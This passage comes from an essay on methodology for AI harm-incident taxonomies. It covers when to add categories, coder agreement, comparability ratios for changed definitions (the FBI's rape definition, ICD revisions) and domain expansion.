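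The models' disagreements also help find odd cases with little effort. When all three chose different categories, Lambros and Wilson marked the incident as ambiguous. Some of these will be badly written reports, and others may be harms that fit none of the listed categories well. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for workplace accidents, in which software accepts high-confidence classifications and sends a report to an expert when several classes seem plausible.

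Coders can agree closely even when the taxonomy is poor. *Whose Risks Count?* had two language models classify incidents by 24 types of risk, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, far above what human coders usually manage on AI harms. But both models came from Anthropic, so they may share blind spots, and their instructions required them to choose one of the 24 types, with no "other" option. Both could classify Colin's estrangement as a "loss of human agency and autonomy", and his case would be no easier to find. The larger model also agreed closely with a person who coded 100 incidents, which makes careless errors less likely, but that person used the same list of types.

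### Adopt it, hold it or drop it

The scheme should decide what would justify a new category before it sees the results, or its staff will be tempted to keep a category they have spent months on. The European Medicines Agency recommends setting and testing the rules for following up a signal in advance, as far as possible, and documenting every decision. An incident scheme might require both a kappa of at least 0.7 on fresh reports and cases from at least two sources that did not influence each other.

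A scheme can also track a possible category without adopting it, or fold it into a broader one. The working group behind the security list considered 20 entries for 2026. Ten were already on the list, six are new candidates that it is tracking without publishing them in the top ten, and four were narrower risks that it folded into broader ones. Incidents under those four keep the narrower label and also count towards the broader category. Folding suits a harm with ten known cases. "Estrangement" could sit inside "psychological harm", where anyone can search for it, and become a separate category later if more cases appear.

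### How to keep the old counts usable

Every new category takes cases from other categories, which changes their counts. A scheme can limit the confusion by numbering the versions of its taxonomy and storing the version with each label. A researcher can then tell whether a case is missing from "estrangement" because a coder rejected it or because the category did not exist yet. Renaming a category also needs a new version number. For example, Paeth and colleagues plan to bring the AI Incident Database's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", and the two terms may not cover exactly the same events.

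The scheme should also recode its old reports, or at least a random sample of them. For a new category, it should recheck reports filed under "other" and under the categories where coders may have forced such cases. When a scheme widens an existing category, it can calculate a *comparability ratio*, the number of cases under the new definition divided by the number under the old one in the same set of reports.

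Suppose the scheme widens "psychological harm" to include estrangement. Coders apply both definitions to the same sample and find 58 cases under the new one and 40 under the old one, a ratio of 1.45. Last year's published count of 200 used the old definition, so the estimate under the new one is 200 × 1.45 = 290. If this year's count is 310, the increase from that estimate is about 7%, whereas comparing 310 with the published 200 would give an increase of 55%.

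Health statisticians calculate such ratios when the International Classification of Diseases changes. The US National Center for Health Statistics coded the same death certificates from 1996 under the ninth and tenth editions. Under the tenth, it counted about 55% more deaths from Alzheimer's disease and about 30% fewer from influenza and pneumonia.

A comparability ratio corrects only for the change in definition. It is calculated from reports that the scheme already had, so if publicity about the new category encourages more people to report, the ratio will not remove that effect. This is one reason why no single correction could explain the rise in recorded stalking. The ratio also doesn't show how many cases moved into or out of the category. The 58 cases might include all of the original 40, or 30 of them and 28 others. The ratio can change as the mix of cases changes, so a scheme should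 recalculate it for as long as it publishes both series.

### Two definitions of rape, side by side

The FBI published two series when it changed its definition of rape. Since the late 1920s it had counted only "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". That left out male victims, most forms of penetration, and attacks without consent or force. The new definition, which took effect in January 2013, covers penetration of the vagina or anus with any body part or object, and oral penetration by a sex organ, without the victim's consent.

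Thousands of police agencies could not all change their forms and software on the same day, so for several years the FBI accepted figures under either definition and published national estimates for both. For 2014 it estimated 84,041 rapes under the old definition and 116,645 under the new one, a ratio of 1.39. For 2016 the figures were 95,730 and 130,603, a ratio of 1.36. The estimates rose under the old definition too, so the change of definition did not explain the whole increase. A reader with only the old figure for 2012 and the new one for 2014 could not have told how much of the difference came from the new definition.

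The conversion was possible partly because some agencies already sent the FBI details of each incident. Their system had separate codes for rape, sodomy and sexual assault with an object, so analysts could add these together to approximate the new definition. They could not do this for agencies that sent only monthly totals. The FBI stopped collecting figures under the old definition in 2017, after four years of overlap with the new one.

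The two series did not recover the cases that the old definition had excluded for more than 80 years. They also could not show how many more victims would have gone to the police if the official definition had included them.

### How readily should a scheme add categories?

The main argument for adding categories quickly is that until a harm has a label, researchers can't search for it and nobody can tell a regulator how many cases there are. After the attacks of September 2001, most of the increase in hate crime against ethnic groups was recorded in a category that didn't specify the victims' ethnic group. Recoding can fix some of this later, but it can't add reports from people who, as Felstiner and colleagues would predict, never report because they have no name for what happened to them.

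Having too many categories also causes problems. Counts in small categories are unstable, and coders may split one harm among several of them. Coders also make more mistakes between similar categories, as Lambros and Wilson found. The number of categories can also change a study's conclusions. *Whose Risks Count?* measured how often companies' financial filings had never mentioned the type of risk behind an incident. The figure was 50% of incidents when risks were divided into 24 types and 42% when they were divided into seven broad domains. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a taxonomy can cover everything without overlap and still be detailed enough to be informative.

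Categories can also stretch after a scheme adopts them, which the sociologist Joel Best calls "domain expansion". In *Threatened Children* (1990), he describes how campaigners who had won recognition for one problem attached further claims to it. "Child abuse" first referred to badly beaten small children and came to include neglect, sexual abuse and emotional harm. Best also points out that campaigners often illustrate a problem with its most terrible cases but estimate its size using the broadest definition. An AI category could stretch in the same way if people illustrated it with a suicide but counted everyone who had ever believed a flattering reply.

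Valerie Jenness applied the idea to hate crime in *Social Movement Growth, Domain Expansion, and Framing Processes* (1995). She traced how gay and lesbian organisations documented violence against their communities and won recognition for it as part of a wider problem. In her account, expansion is how a group that the original definition overlooked gets counted. That kind of expansion is hard to object to, as is much of the widening of "child abuse", since neglected children really were suffering. Widening a definition does harm mostly when readers don't notice it, because they then mistake the change for a worsening problem. Version numbers and parallel series address that directly, but they don't address Best's point about terrible examples, which is about whether people present the figures honestly.

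A scheme also has to settle who decides whether to add a category. Editors can act quickly, but they know mainly the cases that reach them. Developers understand the technology but have an interest in keeping embarrassing categories off the list. Campaigners often know the victims but have an interest in a high count. The security list combines a survey of about 29 practitioners with the incident data, and the survey gets three-quarters of the weight. Lambros and Wilson defend this weighting because the data include only what reaches public databases, but they admit that practitioners are influenced by what they have read recently and by last year's list. The survey and incident rankings agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.20 and an uncertainty range that included zero.

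Neither source is much help with a truly new harm, which has few recorded cases and no experts, so it seems best to let anyone propose a provisional category, including the people who say they were harmed, and to be stricter about making it permanent. Coders can test whether the definition works by measuring their agreement with a kappa score. But whether the harm matters enough to count is a value judgement, which a panel that includes affected people is better placed to make. Each provisional category should have a review date. If few cases have arrived by then, the scheme can retire the category and return its reports to "other", keeping the old label attached in case someone needs it later.
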